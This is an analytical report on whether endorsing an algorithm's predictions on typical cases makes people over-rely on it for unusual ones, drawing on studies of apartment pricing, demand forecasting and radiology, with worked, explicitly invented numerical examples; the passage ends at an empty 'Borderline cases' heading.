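# Does endorsing an algorithm's typical predictions make people over-trust it on unusual cases?

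## Typical cases, unusual cases and the question of spill-over

Many organisations let an algorithm make a first prediction (a price, a diagnosis, a defendant's risk of reoffending) and leave the final decision to a person. The algorithm learns from past cases, so it tends to do well on new cases that resemble them and worse on cases that don't. The person often can't tell from the screen which kind of case they have. One remedy is to endorse the prediction when the case is typical, warn the person when it is unusual, or do both. But someone who repeatedly reads that the prediction is reliable may keep following the algorithm on unusual cases, when they should trust it less.

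Apartment prices make a good example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two features. It added $350,000 per bathroom to $1,000 per square foot and then subtracted $260,000. That crude formula accounted for 82% of the variance in prices. Here is what it gives for three one-bedroom apartments from the experiments:

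| Apartment | Predicted price | Sale price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 925 sq ft | $1,015,000 | $925,000 | +10% |
| 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 | +83% |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | none (the researchers made it up) | unknown |

The formula goes wrong on the second apartment because it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Among the twenty ordinary apartments in the first experiment, every one with two bathrooms also had two or three bedrooms. So the $350,000 that the formula adds for a second bathroom probably includes some of the value of other features that usually accompany one. A one-bedroom apartment lacks those features, but the formula still added the full amount.

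An endorsed prediction for a typical case is more likely to be accurate, but it can still be far off. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test phase, the two-feature model missed the sale price by 1% to 33%, and by about 15% on average. It undervalued one three-bedroom apartment by $560,000, a larger error in dollars than the $541,000 on the unusual one-bedroom, though only 22% of the price.

### Typical, unusual and borderline cases

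A typical case, or inlier, has features that resemble the algorithm's training data. An unusual case, or outlier, has features outside what those data cover, so the algorithm has to extrapolate. A case can be unusual because a single value lies beyond the range of the training data, such as a 9,000-square-foot apartment, or because it combines ordinary values that rarely occur together. The one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment in the table is unusual in the second way, since neither number is odd by itself. It came from the researchers' own sales data and is a milder example than a true extrapolation. The invented three-bathroom apartment is more extreme.

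Some cases fall on the border between typical and unusual. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, uses the term "fringelier" for a data point with features only marginally outside the training range. If the largest apartment in the training data measured 2,000 square feet, one of 2,050 would qualify. A simple range check would label it unusual, but the prediction might still be good.

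These terms describe single cases, while distribution shift means that the cases an algorithm meets in use differ as a group from the cases it learned from. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, simulated a shift by training a model to predict reoffending on older defendants and then testing it on younger ones. Statisticians call a shift covariate shift when only the inputs change and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, as when one-bedroom apartments with extra bathrooms become more common. A market crash would be a different sort of shift, because the same apartment would now sell for a different price, and a message based only on the apartment's features would not reflect that change.

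Liu and colleagues also point out that most experiments on people working with algorithms split one data set at random into training and test cases. The test cases therefore resemble the training cases by design, so researchers can learn very little about unusual cases from such an experiment, however many people take part.

### What the messages look like

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a warning in red text that read, "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." Another line asked them to take the configuration into account when making their predictions. The warning did not mention the model, so participants had to infer that its prediction for an unusual apartment was doubtful. A more direct warning would add that the training data included few apartments like this one and that the predicted price may be far off.

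An endorsement instead appears on typical cases. For the one-bathroom apartment in the table, it might read, "This apartment is typical of the model's training data. You can rely on the predicted price." For the two-bathroom apartment, a system that only endorses would show the features, the prediction and a blank space where the message usually appears.

Both kinds of message differ from a general warning, such as a "predictions may be inaccurate" banner on every screen. The banner applies to the algorithm as a whole and doesn't distinguish one apartment from another. A message about a particular case requires a procedure for sorting cases, which can be as simple as checking each feature against its range in the training data. For trickier combinations of features, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect outliers.

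### Following an algorithm and trusting it

Reliance is the behaviour of following an algorithm, while trust is a belief or attitude about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the research on this distinction and note that either can occur without the other. A person may think highly of a system and never consult its advice, or think little of it and have no choice but to use it.

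When people predict prices, they can rely on the algorithm to different degrees. The adjustment is how much a person changes the algorithm's prediction before submitting their own, and a small adjustment means heavy reliance. The deviation from the optimal prediction is how far the person's final answer is from the best answer possible with the available information. Suppose someone sees a prediction of $1,190,000 for the two-bathroom apartment and submits $1,000,000. The adjustment is $190,000. If we use the sale price of $649,000 as the best answer (in practice nobody knows it at the time), the deviation is $351,000. This person corrected the algorithm in the right direction but still relied on it far too much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "deviation" for what this report calls the adjustment.

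A small adjustment can also mislead, because the person may have arrived at nearly the same price independently, without being influenced by the algorithm. To check for this, researchers can collect an estimate before showing the prediction and compute the weight of advice, which is how far the person's estimate moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the algorithm's. It equals 1 for someone who adopts the prediction and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it.

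Over-reliance is harder to define. The literature usually defines it as accepting incorrect advice. But the comparison of definitions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that this counts a person as over-reliant if they were wrong before seeing the advice, received wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice may have had no influence. The definition is also a problem for prices, because nearly every price prediction is at least slightly incorrect. A workable definition has to compare following the algorithm with the alternatives. Over-reliance is following the algorithm when one's own judgement, or a larger adjustment to the prediction, would do better.

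In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally define over-reliance for choices between two recommendations. A person's reliance level is the probability that they take the algorithm's recommendation when it differs from their own. A person over-relies if this level is higher than that of an ideally rational person with the same information. Over-reliance is therefore defined by a rate across many cases.

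### Two opposite predictions

Suppose a participant prices twenty apartments. Eighteen are typical and carry an endorsement. The two unusual ones carry no message.

On the first account, the endorsements spill over to unusual cases. The participant reads eighteen times that the model is reliable here, but remembers only that it is reliable. Their opinion of the whole model rises, so when they see the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, they take less off its price than they would have without the messages. Lee and See (2004) give a reason to take this account seriously. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, they argue that trust guides reliance particularly when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding of the system impractical. An apartment unlike any of the previous eighteen is arguably such a situation,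 where the participant has only their general trust in the model to go on.

On the second account, endorsements have the opposite effect. After seeing a few, the participant learns that good predictions are marked. When an apartment then appears without a mark, the participant can infer something from its absence, which someone who had seen no messages could not. The participant becomes suspicious and takes more off the price. If this contrast effect is strong, endorsing typical cases implicitly warns participants about the others.

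Each account depends on an assumption that may not hold. Contrast requires people to notice that an endorsement is missing and to assume that the system checked the case and withheld its approval. Participants who think the messages appear at random, or who have stopped reading them, will not conclude this. Spill-over requires people to take "this prediction is reliable" to be about the algorithm in general. They have less reason to do so the more carefully the message ties its approval to the features of the apartment. It is also possible that an endorsement affects only the case it accompanies.

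### The comparison that decides between them

The test needs two groups, assigned at random, who price the same apartments with the same predictions. One group sees endorsements on typical cases and no other messages. The other sees no messages at all. The quantity of interest is then

spill-over = (mean adjustment on unusual cases, no messages) − (mean adjustment on unusual cases, endorsements only).

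Suppose the group without messages takes $250,000 off the two-bathroom apartment. If the endorsement group takes off only $150,000, the endorsements have spilled over by $100,000. If it takes off $350,000, there is a contrast effect. A difference near zero could mean that neither effect occurred or that both did and cancelled out, but the net effect is what matters to a designer.

Spill-over in this sense means that people rely more on the model, which is over-reliance only if they end up relying on it too much. The right correction for this apartment was $541,000, so reducing the correction from $250,000 to $150,000 makes people's estimates worse. If they had been cutting the price by $800,000, trusting the model somewhat more would have helped. A complete test therefore measures both how much people adjust the model's predictions on unusual cases and how far their own predictions deviate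 from the optimal ones.

A group that sees endorsements and warnings together can't be used to test for spill-over, because the warnings act directly on the unusual cases and may hide it. Finding that endorsements widen the gap between people's adjustments on typical and unusual cases isn't enough either, because the gap also widens if people leave the typical predictions alone and treat the unusual ones as they did before.

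The unusual cases should come late, because spill-over can occur only after participants have seen some endorsed cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put theirs last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. They also withheld the true prices during the test phase. If participants learned after each apartment what it had sold for, one large error could undo any effect of the endorsements.

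### Why trust ratings and average accuracy don't settle it

A higher trust rating would fit both accounts, so asking people how much they trust the algorithm, though much easier, would not distinguish between them. A participant may trust the algorithm more because it openly marks which predictions are good, and for the same reason rely less on its unmarked predictions for unusual cases.

Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the simple model with its workings visible rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than participants who saw a complex model as a black box. Yet their own prices were no closer to the model's. The confidence gap was small, and a repeat of the experiment with lower prices found no significant difference in confidence. Careful studies measure both ratings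 and behaviour. For example, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recorded how often people revised their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it.

Average accuracy fails for a different reason, which is that typical cases dominate the average. Take ten apartments, eight typical and two unusual, with invented numbers:

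| Mean deviation from the optimal prediction | No messages | Endorsements only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight typical cases | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Two unusual cases | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| All ten | $88,000 | $72,000 |

Endorsements cut the overall figure in the bottom row by 18% here, which looks like a success on its own, but they make the unusual cases 40% worse.

An average reliance rate can also hide spill-over. Suppose a person and the algorithm disagree on ten cases. The algorithm has the better answer on the eight typical ones and the person on the two unusual ones, so the ideal reliance level is 80%. Someone who follows the algorithm on both unusual cases and six of the typical ones also has a reliance level of 80%, and so doesn't over-rely by the definition of Guo and colleagues. Their framework splits the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, from following the algorithm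 too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. This person's loss is entirely discrimination loss. Neither total shows which cases the errors fell on, so detecting spill-over requires looking at the unusual cases separately. The 28% improvement that DiSorbo and colleagues report for endorsements in their abstract is also an overall average, and by itself it is compatible with spill-over, with contrast or with neither.

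## Why people correct typical and unusual predictions by similar amounts

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo and colleagues, starts from the hypothesis that people change an algorithm's predictions by similar amounts whether the case is typical or unusual. The paper calls this "naïve adjusting behavior". Someone who behaves this way changes typical predictions too much and unusual ones too little, so they over-rely on the algorithm for unusual cases even before they see an endorsement.

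### The bias adjustment framework

The hypothesis rests on a simple model of the algorithm's errors, which DiSorbo and colleagues call a bias adjustment framework. Part of each error is random, and nobody can correct it in advance. The rest is bias, the average amount by which the algorithm predicts too high or too low on cases of that kind. The bias is small on typical cases and larger on unusual ones. The best adjustment cancels the bias, so it should also be larger on unusual cases.

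Suppose an algorithm predicts weekly sales. On average it is right for typical products and 20 units too low for unusual ones, so people should add nothing to a typical prediction and 20 to an unusual one. Half the products are of each kind. Here is how several ways of adjusting turn out:

| Added on typical | Added on unusual | Deviation on typical | Deviation on unusual | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
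| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A person who adds 10 throughout has the algorithm's overall bias exactly right and still misses every best prediction by 10. If they decide to trust the algorithm more and add only 4, the average stays the same, because they lose on unusual products what they gain on typical ones. They can only do better by treating the two kinds differently. As long as both adjustments lie between 0 and 20,

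average deviation = 10 − ½ × (units added on unusual products − units added on typical products).

So the average depends only on the gap between the two adjustments, and it can improve while the deviation on unusual products grows.

The even split keeps the arithmetic simple, but most algorithms in use are presumably used on far more typical cases than unusual ones. If nine products in ten are typical, someone who adds the same amount *a* to every prediction has an average deviation of 0.9*a* + 0.1(20 − *a*), or 2 + 0.8*a*. This is smallest when *a* is zero, so a person who can't tell the products apart does best on average by accepting every prediction, which leaves the full 20-unit error on the unusual ones. If the product range later changes so that half the products are unusual, the average deviation from accepting every prediction rises from 2 to 10. In a February 2024 version of their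 paper, which appears in Harvard Business School's *Publications* list, DiSorbo and Ferreira name covariate shift as a frequent source of outliers.

The framework also requires the errors to tend in one direction. The apartment formula overvalued the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and a sensible person could guess this from its features. But if an algorithm's predictions for unusual cases are too high as often as they are too low, the bias is zero and the best standard adjustment is also zero, however large the errors are. A person can then improve on a prediction only by knowing something about the particular case.

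### What the first experiment found

DiSorbo and colleagues tested the hypothesis online by comparing participants who saw only typical cases, only unusual cases, or both. Adjusting every prediction by the same amount does no harm when people see only one kind of case, since that amount suits them all, but it hurts people who see a mixture. Participants who saw both kinds had an absolute deviation from the optimal prediction that was 143% to 176% larger than in the groups that saw a single kind. In the sales example, if the single-kind groups missed the optimal prediction by 4 units, the mixed group would have missed it by about 10 or 11.

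The result is a range, probably because the mixed group was compared with two others, one that saw only typical cases and one that saw only unusual cases. If so, the deviations in those two groups were within about 14% of each other. People who saw only unusual cases would then have come about as close to the best predictions as people who saw only typical ones. That would mean participants could make large corrections but had trouble making them on the right cases.

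The paper's abstract leaves out the task, the number of participants, their pay and the mean adjustment in each group. The missing adjustments matter most, because "unable to sufficiently differentiate" could describe people who added 10 to everything, or people who added 5 to typical predictions and 15 to unusual ones. The abstract also doesn't say how participants were supposed to learn the size of the bias. If they learned it from feedback, the single-kind groups had one number to learn, while the mixed group had to learn two numbers and when to use each.

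A mixture is therefore a harder task, and even a perfectly rational person might do worse on it. Suppose someone in the sales example recognises the kind of product correctly three times out of four, and their pay falls with the square of their error. Their best policy is to add 15 when a product looks unusual and 5 when it looks typical. Because they sometimes mistake one kind for the other, they add an average of 12.5 to the truly unusual products and 7.5 to the typical ones. Their average deviation is 7.5 and their adjustments look far too similar, even though they have made the best use of what they know.

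DiSorbo and colleagues describe the habit as a behavioural bias, which is fair if participants had the information they needed to recognise the unusual cases, such as the range of each feature in the training data. If they didn't, some of the extra deviation came from missing information. The messages in the later experiments helped people differentiate between typical and unusual predictions, but this doesn't separate bias from missing information, because a message both informs people who couldn't recognise an unusual case and reminds people who hadn't bothered to check.

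### A constant weight and a constant adjustment

Three of the four researchers had found something similar in an earlier project. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. For some products, the participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. In *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan gives the example of a fashion manager who notices a social media trend that the company's forecasting algorithm can't observe. The manager should adjust the forecasts for dresses in that trend and mostly keep the forecasts for the others.

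Participants tended to blend the two predictions in the same proportion every time:

final prediction = *w* × algorithm's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction,

with one weight *w* for all products. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice-weighting. It made people follow the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't, and it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

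Using a constant weight differs from naïve adjusting because it doesn't produce a constant adjustment. Subtracting the algorithm's prediction from both sides of the formula gives an adjustment of (1 − *w*) × (own prediction − algorithm's prediction), which grows with the disagreement. Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 units for both a typical and an unusual product, and the person's own estimates are 100 and 120, both correct. With a weight of one half, they submit 100 and 110, which is the last row of the table. Someone who adds 10 to everything submits 110 twice. Both people's predictions for the unusual product are 10 too low, but the constant adjuster's prediction for the typical product is also 10 too high.

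Giving the algorithm a constant weight and adjusting its predictions by a constant amount produce the same results if the person's own estimates differ from the algorithm's by the same amount on every product. For example, someone who considers the algorithm generally pessimistic might always estimate 20 units more than it predicts. If they give the two numbers equal weight, they will add 10 units to every prediction. So naïve adjusting may be naïve advice-weighting by people who don't consider how unusual a case is when they make their own estimates. Researchers could check this by collecting people's estimates before showing them the prediction. People are holding the weight constant if their adjustments grow in proportion to the disagreement, and the amount constant if their adjustments stay the same size however large the disagreement is.

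Random error complicates the comparison. Most people's estimates for typical products will be somewhat off, and a constant weight carries part of that error into the final answer. This raises some predictions and lowers others, whereas a constant adjustment moves every prediction the same way. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking only for an adjustment that reflects their private information. Under its model, the adjustment gives more accurate predictions, and its advantage grows with the random error people make in handling data that the algorithm already uses. The two methods do equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers supported the model's predictions.

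The remedies in the product study use similar reasoning. Telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. In another experiment, participants learned to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%. Balakrishnan reports a 21% gain from this instruction over feature transparency alone.

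A list of the algorithm's features helps people identify information that they have and it lacks. From a warning about an unusual case, they learn instead that the algorithm was trained on few similar cases, even though it may have all the information they have. Balakrishnan lists missing private information and distribution shift as separate reasons why algorithms fail. In both studies, people distinguish too little between cases where they should follow the algorithm and cases where they shouldn't. The studies don't establish that a single habit causes this, and because their research teams overlap so heavily, their shared interpretation isn't independent confirmation.

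### Radiologists and clinical history

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines professionals who have information that an algorithm lacks. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen. Without the AI prediction, the history brought their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, especially in the cases where its measured value was greatest. When radiologists saw both the history and the AI prediction, their assessments instead moved farther from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

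Some decline in the value of the history is rational. An AI prediction makes the information from the image more precise, so the history adds less. In an invented example, the image alone leaves a variance of 0.50 in the radiologist's estimate, and the history lowers it to 0.33, a gain of 0.17. If the AI prediction has already lowered the variance to 0.33, the same history lowers it only to 0.25, a gain of 0.08. The history loses about half its value even though nobody has made a mistake. But the loss that the INSEAD researchers measured was about 2.6 times the loss in their calibrated Bayesian model. Multiplying the loss in this example by 2.6 would make the gain negative, so radiologists with the AI prediction would do slightly worse with the history than without it.

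Naïve advice-weighting would have a milder effect than a reversal. A radiologist who gave the history the same modest weight in every case would still benefit most where it was most informative, although the benefit would rise less steeply than it should. A reversal suggests that the AI prediction interferes with how radiologists use the history. The behavioural evidence in the working paper fits this. The radiologists stayed active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. The loss appeared at every level of diagnostic ambiguity and in all but the most skilled groups.

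An older experiment with a similar design seems at first to contradict this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists and varied whether they saw AI predictions, clinical history, both or neither. In the part of the experiment that *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each condition. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, but showing them the clinical history did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, which they call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same neglect in a separate experiment where the AI gave qualitative recommendations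 instead of probabilities.

Radiologists can give both the AI and the history too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found a further error that may explain how this happens. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This error counts part of the image twice, which leaves too little weight for the history. In the invented example, the history should have a third of the total weight without AI and a quarter with it. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second reading, as good as their own, will give the history only a fifth. Automation neglect has the opposite effect, so it is uncertain whether double counting explains the INSEAD result.

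Neither radiology study compares cases that are typical for the algorithm with cases that are unusual for it. The nearest result is that AI assistance improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. But an algorithm can be uncertain about a typical case, such as an ordinary X-ray with an ambiguous shadow, and confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

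### Anchoring and inattention

*Warnings and Endorsements* cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty, the classic source for anchoring, which is the tendency to start from a given number and move too little away from it. An algorithm's prediction is an obvious anchor, and anchoring would explain why people correct unusual predictions too little. It explains less well why they correct typical ones. If people make half the correction they should, they add 10 when they should add 20, but they add nothing when no correction is needed. Anchoring should also affect people who see only unusual cases, because the predictions they start from are just as far off. Yet that group deviated much less than the mixed group, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring also isn't always harmful, since the most successful instruction in the product study was, in effect,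 to start from the algorithm's prediction and move away from it only for a reason.

A different kind of anchoring fits the experiment better. *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, another INSEAD working paper, reports an online experiment in which participants who were free to decide how much weight to give an AI's advice stayed close to the weight they had first chosen, a pattern the paper calls initial weight inertia. If people do the same with adjustments, someone who sees only one kind of case can settle on a suitable amount early and keep it, while someone who sees a mixture will use an amount that suits one kind of case on the other kind too. The order of cases should then matter. People who started with a run of typical cases would learn to make small adjustments and keep making them when an unusual case arrived, with or without endorsements.

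It is hard to tell from final answers alone whether someone adjusted from an anchor. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this objection to a study that could observe only whether participants disagreed with the AI. A participant who agreed might have started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little, or might have deferred to it. Numerical predictions are more informative because they show how far a person's answer is from the algorithm's. But someone whose answer is 10 higher could have reached it by adjusting upward from the algorithm's number or by averaging that number with their own estimate.

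Inattention would also produce this pattern. People who don't study a case's features can't notice that it is unusual, so they can only apply a standard adjustment. That works well enough when every case is of one kind. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI gets better, so a very good algorithm can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a related effect in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Yet the same people also responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, so less effort didn't simply mean more deference.

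The INSEAD radiologists kept working but looked less at the history, which suggests that people can be inattentive without seeming lazy. Researchers could separate inattention from ignorance in the prediction task by showing everyone the range of the training data without marking individual cases. People who had lacked this information should then adjust the predictions more appropriately, while inattentive people should adjust them as before.

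This difference matters for endorsements because an endorsement, like a confident prediction, lets people spend less effort on a case. If they become attentive again as soon as a case has no endorsement, the reduced effort does no harm and may leave them more time for unusual cases. But if they keep making less effort on the next case, endorsements could increase over-reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the algorithm.

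## The direct test: endorsements, warnings and both together

In their second experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues tested whether endorsements on typical cases and warnings on unusual ones help people treat the two kinds of prediction differently. Endorsements cut participants' absolute deviation from the optimal prediction by an average of 28%, warnings by 35%, and both together by 49%.

The experiment included an endorsement-only group, which is needed to test for spill-over. But the abstract of *Warnings and Endorsements* doesn't give the mean adjustment on unusual cases for that group or for a comparison group without messages, nor any measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't establish whether spill-over occurred. DiSorbo and colleagues needed every participant's predictions to compute the deviations, so their data should show whether it did.

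### What triggers each message

Both messages depend on a case's feature values, not on the algorithm's confidence in its prediction. The abstract doesn't quote the messages' wording, which could matter a good deal. People could take "You can trust this prediction" as praise for the whole algorithm more easily than they could take a statement about one product's price that way.

The designer also needs a rule for deciding which feature values are unusual. One option is a simple range check on each feature, which fits the paper's definition of a fringelier. The reference list of *Warnings and Endorsements* also includes a 2019 article by Ghorbani on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data while allowing for features that vary together. For two features with correlation *r*, measured as *x* and *y* standard deviations from their averages,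 the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 from the centre of the data. An apartment one standard deviation below average on bedrooms and one above on bathrooms has a squared distance of 10, so it is three times as far from the centre. A range check would endorse both apartments, because each number is ordinary on its own. A Mahalanobis rule with a squared-distance cut-off of 6 would endorse only the first. About 95% of normally distributed training cases fall below that cut-off. The abstract doesn't specify which rule the experiments used.

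DiSorbo and colleagues call their remedy "a simple educational intervention", which suggests that the messages may teach people a general lesson as well as label individual cases. Someone who sees endorsements on only some predictions learns that there are two kinds of case and that the difference matters. That lesson should make them more careful with unusual cases, while the repeated reassurance might make them less careful. A comparison with people who saw no messages measures only the net effect of the two. To separate them, researchers could add a group that hears the lesson once at the start and then sees no labels.

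### What the percentages measure

The abstract doesn't name the baseline for the percentages, but it is presumably a group that saw both kinds of case and no messages. The "average of 28%" could be calculated in different ways, which can give very different results. The most obvious is to average the deviations over all cases and participants in each group and then compare the groups.

In the sales example, the right amount to add is 0 units for typical products and 20 for unusual ones, and half the products are of each kind. Suppose people without messages add 4 to everything, so they miss the best predictions by 4 on typical products and 16 on unusual ones. With endorsements, they add 1 to typical products and 3 to unusual ones, and miss by 1 and 17. The mean deviation falls from 10 to 9, or 10%. But the deviation falls by 75% on typical products and rises by 6% on unusual ones, and averaging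 those two percentages gives a cut of 34%.

The percentages also leave out random error, because deviation is measured from the optimal prediction rather than the actual outcome. Suppose actual sales vary around the optimal prediction with a standard deviation of 20 units. Someone who always misses the optimal prediction by 10 units has a typical error (root mean square) of 22.4 units against actual sales. If they cut the miss by 49%, to 5.1 units, the typical error falls to 20.6 units, an improvement of only 8%. It makes sense for the experiment to exclude random error, since participants can't reduce it, but a company that compared its forecasts with its sales would see a much smaller gain than 49%.

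In the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases deviated from the optimal prediction 2.4 to 2.8 times as much as those who saw one kind. If the baseline group in the second experiment did about as badly, endorsements would bring that ratio down to between 1.7 and 2.0, warnings to between 1.6 and 1.8, and both together to between 1.2 and 1.4. Endorsements alone would then remove a little under half of the extra deviation from seeing a mixture, and both messages about four fifths. These estimates are rough and assume that the two experiments used similar tasks and participants.

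### How a better average can hide spill-over

Now suppose that people without messages add 10 units to every prediction, and that endorsements work well on the products they accompany, so that the adjustment on typical products falls from 10 to 2. The average improves in each of three possible outcomes on the unusual products:

| | Added on typical | Added on unusual | Deviation on typical | Deviation on unusual | Average deviation |
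|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Endorsements, spill-over | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Endorsements, no effect on unusual | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Endorsements, contrast | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

In the spill-over row, people do worse on unusual products than they would without any messages, yet their average deviation still falls by 30%. That is close to the 28% in the experiment, but the similarity means nothing because the row's numbers are invented. The gap between the two adjustments also widens in all three endorsement rows, so the finding that endorsements help people differentiate their adjustments is consistent with all of them.

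A 28% average improvement could hide a deviation on unusual products up to 44% worse than without messages. With the same baseline, the average deviation would fall from 10 to 7.2. If the endorsements had reduced the deviation on typical products to zero, the deviation on unusual ones would have to be 14.4, which is 44% worse. If the endorsements had done nothing for typical products, the deviation on unusual ones would be 4.4, or 56% better. Any value in between is also possible.

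An even split between typical and unusual products limits the possible harm. If nine products in ten are typical, a one-unit improvement on typical products offsets a nine-unit loss on unusual ones. People could then stop correcting the unusual predictions altogether, doubling their deviation from 10 to 20, and the average would still fall by 28% if the deviation on typical products fell from 10 to 5.8. The share of unusual cases in the experiment would narrow the possibilities, but the abstract doesn't give it.

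Someone who cares only about the total number of units missed could reasonably accept this trade. It is less attractive if costs rise faster than the size of the error, as when one badly overstocked product ties up a whole warehouse. If the cost equals the square of the deviation, the extreme case above, with deviations of 0 and 14.4, has an average cost of about 104, compared with 100 without messages. So endorsements could cut the average deviation by 28% and still leave the company slightly worse off.

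The adjustments on unusual cases would settle the question only if the groups were large enough. Suppose participants' mean adjustments on unusual products have a standard deviation of 8 units, and each group has 100 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 2.2 units on each side of the estimate. A spill-over of 2 units, as in the table, would not be statistically significant, though the improvement in the average might be obvious. With 400 people in each group, the interval would extend about 1.1 units on each side. A report of "no significant difference" on unusual cases would therefore mean little without the interval.

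### What the two messages do together

Compared with no messages, endorsements alone cut the deviation by 28%, warnings alone by 35% and both together by 49%. If each message removed the same share of the error with or without the other, the two together would leave 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.468 of the original deviation. That would be a cut of 53%, four points more than the actual cut.

That difference is probably too small to interpret. If each group had 100 participants whose deviations had a standard deviation of half the group's mean, the shortfall would be less than one standard error. A shortfall of this size would reach statistical significance only with roughly 520 people per group.

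Multiplying the two shares makes sense for remedies that work on the same errors, such as two proofreaders checking the same page, but endorsements and warnings appear on different cases. If each message affected only the cases it accompanied, and worked as well together as alone, the reductions would add up to 63%. The actual figure is 14 points lower, a gap of just under two standard errors if we assume the same invented sample. This gap could be due to chance, but it is more interesting than the other one.

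The gap could arise because people learn something from missing messages. A participant who sees only warnings and fully understands the system knows that every case without a warning is typical, so endorsements would add no information. The same applies to warnings for someone who sees only endorsements. If everyone reasoned this way, endorsements, warnings and both together would all produce the same improvement. Adding the second type of message did help, so people apparently didn't learn everything they could from the first, but it helped less than it would have if they had learned nothing from missing messages. Fatigue could also explain the gap, since people may read each message less carefully when every case carries one.

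The rise from 28% to 49% does not by itself show that warnings repaired damage done by endorsements. The next table shows three invented patterns that each reproduce all the published percentages. Each pair gives the deviation on typical products, then the deviation on unusual ones. As before, half the products are unusual, and people without messages add 10 to everything.

| Messages | If endorsements spill over | If they don't affect unusual cases | If they create contrast | Average deviation | Cut |
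|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 | |
| Endorsements | 2.4 and 12 | 4.4 and 10 | 6.4 and 8 | 7.2 | 28% |
| Warnings | 5.2 and 7.8 | 7.2 and 5.8 | 9.2 and 3.8 | 6.5 | 35% |
| Both | 2.4 and 7.8 | 4.4 and 5.8 | 6.4 and 3.8 | 5.1 | 49% |

In all three patterns, adding warnings to endorsements reduces the deviation on unusual products by 4.2 units. If endorsements spill over, 2 of those units undo the harm from the endorsements and the other 2.2 are the warnings' own benefit. If endorsements don't affect unusual cases, all 4.2 are the warnings' own benefit. If endorsements create contrast, people were already more careful with unusual products and the warnings make them more careful still. The combined result is equally good in all three patterns, so a designer can't tell from it which one is happening.

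Whether spill-over or contrast is at work would matter a great deal if the warnings later failed, for example if a software update removed them but left the endorsements in place. With spill-over, the deviation on unusual products would rise to 12, which is worse than showing no messages. With contrast, it would rise only to 8, which is still better than showing no messages.

In all three patterns, warnings alone leave a smaller deviation on unusual products than endorsements alone do. This follows from the published percentages if, as the table assumes, people respond to a marked case in the same way whether or not the other message is in use. If that assumption is right, the warning is the better choice for a designer who can show only one kind of message and is mainly worried about unusual cases.

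### Borderline cases

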